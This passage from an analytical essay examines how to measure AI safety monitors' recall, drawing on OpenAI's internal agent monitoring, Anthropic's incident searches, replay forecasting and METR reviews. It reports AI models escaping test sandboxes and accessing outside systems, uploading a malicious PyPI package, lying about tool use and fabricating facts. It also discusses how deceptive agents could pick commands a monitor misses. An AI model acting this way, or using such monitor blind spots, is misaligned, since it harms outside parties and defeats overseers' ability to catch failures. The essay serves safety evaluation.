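Labelling errors affect the false positive rate least, because a developer can measure it on ordinary traffic without any labelled failures. Counting only flags on runs labelled harmless is riskier than counting all flags, since it leaves out the 1,000 harmless runs mislabelled as failures. A monitor that flagged all 1,000 and no other harmless runs would appear to have no false positives, although its true rate is one in 10,000.

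Recall measured on confirmed outcomes also remains valid for failures that come about in the same way as those in the test. If a monitor flags all of 59 independent deletions that a script has confirmed, the claim that its recall on such deletions exceeds 95% still holds, whatever the agents' motives were. But the claim doesn't carry over from careless agents to deceptive ones, because a deceptive agent, unlike a careless one, might try to hide a deletion by choosing a command that the monitor is likely to miss. Motive can therefore change a monitor's recall even when it doesn't affect whether the label is correct.

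A developer that manufactures deception by instructing agents to deceive can report recall on those agents, provided that the test confirms what they did. To call the same figure recall on strategic deception, the developer would also need evidence about the agents' motives, which the test doesn't provide. The lack of this evidence also undermines stronger claims, such as being 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a particular harmful goal. Cooney and colleagues consider such claims well beyond what current detectors can support.

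## Observation of deployed systems

Failures found in real use come from the natural distribution, so a developer doesn't have to argue that they are realistic. But the monitor itself usually finds most of them, and the failures it misses tend to go uncounted, so the results overstate how well it works.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI had run the system for five months and monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent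 scheming.

The number of failures this zero rules out depends on the monitor's recall. If K such failures happened and the monitor catches each with probability R, it misses all of them with probability (1 − R)ᴷ. With a recall of 90%, OpenAI could be 95% confident that at most one had happened. With 50% the limit is 4, with 10% it is 28, and with 1% it is about 300. These limits don't depend on the number of trajectories monitored, so finding none in ten times as many would lower the limit on the failure rate but not on the number of failures the monitor could have missed.

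OpenAI's main evidence about its monitor's recall is a comparison with employee reports. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported and also found incidents that nobody had reported. This is reassuring about obvious failures, but employees report only what they notice, and those failures are probably easy for a monitor to catch.

Suppose 1,000 failures happened, 200 obvious and 800 subtle. Employees report a tenth of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, which makes 20 reports. The monitor catches all the obvious failures and a tenth of the subtle ones. It therefore catches all 20 reported failures, yet its recall is 28%. Even if employees noticed failures at random, 20 matches out of 20 would show only that recall exceeds 86%, with 95% confidence. The incidents that only the monitor caught prove that employees miss some failures, but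 they give no information about the failures that both miss.

Alerts from deliberate tests are more useful, provided the developer also records the attempts that caused no alert. An outside team can make such attempts harder to catch. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. These findings don't measure the monitor's recall, since they don't show how often an agent would exploit the vulnerabilities, but they do reveal weaknesses that agreement with employees hadn't.

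### Traffic that no monitor reads

A record of zero alerts covers only the traffic that the monitor reads, and OpenAI's account concerned internal coding work. In July 2026 the company disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that they accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident happened during testing, so it doesn't contradict the March figures, but those figures would have misled anyone who took them to describe OpenAI's models in general.

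The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger gap, in which Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous weapons requests didn't run on its human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so the absence of alerts gave no information about whether dangerous requests had occurred. If half of all failures happen in traffic that a monitor doesn't cover, its recall can't exceed 50%.

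### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Suppose that reviewers check every trajectory a monitor flags and confirm 20 failures, while 10 million trajectories remain unflagged. If M of those are failures too, then

recall = 20 / (20 + M).

Reviewing only the flagged cases amounts to assuming that M, the number of failures the monitor missed, is zero. This gives a recall of 100% for any monitor that catches at least one failure. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when only patients who test positive get the more thorough examination that could show whether the test was right.

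The bias also affects comparisons between monitors. Suppose a new monitor catches 15 of the 20 known failures and 30 others that the old monitor missed. If the developer treats every trajectory the old monitor didn't flag as harmless, the new monitor appears to have 75% recall and 30 false alarms, although it catches more than twice as many failures as the old one. Training on the confirmed cases has a similar effect, because the new version learns from failures the old one could already detect, while the failures it missed are labelled harmless in the training data.

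To estimate M, reviewers have to read unflagged trajectories. Suppose they pick 10,000 at random and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 could still be failures, or about 3,000 of the 10 million. The lower limit on recall is then 20/3,020, or 0.7%. At ten minutes per trajectory, these reviews would take one person about a working year. Showing that the monitor catches more than half of failures would take about 1.4 million reviews, all finding no failures.

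### Looking where missed failures are likely

Random review is inefficient because nearly all the trajectories are obviously harmless. Reviewers can use the monitor's scores to focus their search, since many missed failures may have scored just below the threshold. Suppose they split their 10,000 reviews equally between the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged trajectories and the other 9.95 million, choosing at random within each group. Each trajectory in the first group then has a 10% chance of review, compared with about 0.05% in the second.

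If the reviewers again find nothing, the limit on M is about 3 divided by the chance that a missed failure gets reviewed. That chance depends on how many of the missed failures have high scores.

| Method of review | Share of missed failures in the high-scoring group | Chance that a missed failure is reviewed | Limit on missed failures | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Irrelevant | 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.7% |
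| Half in the high-scoring group | 80% | 8% | 37 | 35% |
| Half in the high-scoring group | 50% | 5% | 60 | 25% |
| Half in the high-scoring group | 10% | 1% | 290 | 6% |
| Half in the high-scoring group | 0% | 0.05% | 6,000 | 0.3% |

With the same amount of work, the limit can fall from 3,000 to 37, but only if the monitor tends to score failures higher than harmless runs. In the last row, the monitor has a complete blind spot for the failures and gives them the same low scores as harmless runs, which makes the limit twice as high as with random review.

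Reviewers can weight the failures they find, as in importance sampling. Each failure in the high-scoring group stands for 10, and each one in the other group stands for 1,990. Two failures in the high-scoring group would give an estimate of 20 missed failures and a recall of 50%. One more failure in the low-scoring group would raise the estimate to about 2,000 and lower recall to 1%. The estimate of missed failures is unbiased however well or badly the scores predict failure, but if there are few low-scoring failures, the sample will usually contain none of them.

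A developer could insert failures into real trajectories to estimate what share of missed failures receive high scores. The limit would then be less reliable for kinds of failure missing from the inserted set, because the monitor may also give low scores to failures that nobody thought to insert. Ranking the unflagged trajectories with a second monitor from a different provider would help to the extent that the two monitors miss different failures.

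### A search that missed a case

Anthropic's search of its own records shows how such gaps arise. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, the company looked for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and its follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth. The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts that an AI agent had selected as possibly having internet access. The agent had left out some transcripts that did have access, and staff came across them in August while preparing transcripts for METR.

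The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, mainly because it relied less on guesses about where to look. But finding all four known cases shows only that recall exceeds 47%, with 95% confidence. That estimate also assumes the cases are independent, but all four came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic designed the search with them in mind.

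The incidents also let Anthropic test its monitors on a few serious natural failures, which most developers lack. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth. With only three incidents, this result is consistent with any recall between about 9% and 99%.

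A single miss can still be informative. Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried the company most. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated its actions as having no real consequences. Manufactured failures in which agents openly plan harm would not have exposed this weakness.

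One real failure can also be used to generate many artificial ones. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulated test, and the same model took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. Nobody instructed the models to attack outsiders, so these failures are closer to natural ones than failures from agents given a secret malicious task. But the newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The failures are also all variations on one scenario, so they would train a monitor on only one failure mode.

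### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Searching old records reveals how earlier models failed. To estimate how a new model will fail before its release, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real conversations with it. Their method, which OpenAI has begun to use in its safety reviews, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
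2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. For every kind of misbehaviour on the list, have a grading model count the responses that show it. The resulting share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool results. For GPT-5.4, the team filed forecasts before the release and a revised set afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the revised forecasts, per 100,000 responses.

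| Behaviour | Forecast | Rate after release | Rate for the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25 |
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. But over all 20 behaviours, it did no better on average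 than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. These figures don't measure the grader's mistakes, so the forecast can look perfect even if the grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release.

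### The lowest rate that replay can detect

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common to be detected reliably, at about one in 35,000 conversations, even when 700,000 are sampled. The team assumed that its audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. To be 99.5% sure of ten appearances, it needed an expected count of 20. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

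For more common failures, replay is a good source of examples for a monitor. The new model produces them spontaneously, in response to real users, and in roughly natural proportions. If a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 replays, a million replays would yield about ten examples. The models also rarely classify replays as evaluations. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1% of replayed conversations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

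To reach rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the selection. Uesato and colleagues used this approach on simulated drivers and humanoids. Replaying old conversations can't reveal failures that depend on something absent from them, such as a tool that only the new model has.

### Public conversations and simulated tools

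Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from 100,000 of its conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely related to agents as for other behaviours. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's average error of a factor of 3.6 across the eight misalignment categories, which include all six, so the finding that the agent-related errors are larger is more reliable than the figure of 37.

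Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

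A third model then tried to tell real trajectories from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. This is impressive for typical runs, but rare failures often depend on unusual details. Running a command on a copy of the code could reproduce a deletion caused by a misleading folder, if the copy included that folder. But the simulator would have to invent a cloud provider's response to a destructive call.

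### Why crashes are easier to count

Waymo's driverless cars have a better record to learn from. Over 271 million miles, they had about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. That is enough data to estimate the reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% if the human figure is treated as exact. Only deaths are still too rare for such a comparison.

The count is also more trustworthy than a count of alerts, because a crash with injuries leaves damage and a victim whether or not the car's software detected a problem. Some failures of coding agents can similarly be found without a monitor. The owner of a deleted database will usually notice, so complaints and requests to restore backups could give a developer an independent list of failures. That list would leave out failures that an agent successfully hid, and there is also no human failure rate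 to compare those with.

### An outside judgement of the evidence

METR has assessed how much confidence Anthropic's monitoring and testing can support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, and describes its monitoring in an appendix. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

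Jurkovic and colleagues based part of their judgement on examples that Anthropic left out of the published report. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There is a good reason to withhold a monitor's known weaknesses, since future models could learn about them from their training data. But outsiders then see only a selected set of results, like a developer who reviews only flagged cases, and here the selection made the monitoring look better.

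The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine trajectories themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR has since obtained much wider access for the four cybersecurity incidents, including to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened, which would allow it to look for failures that Anthropic's own searches missed.
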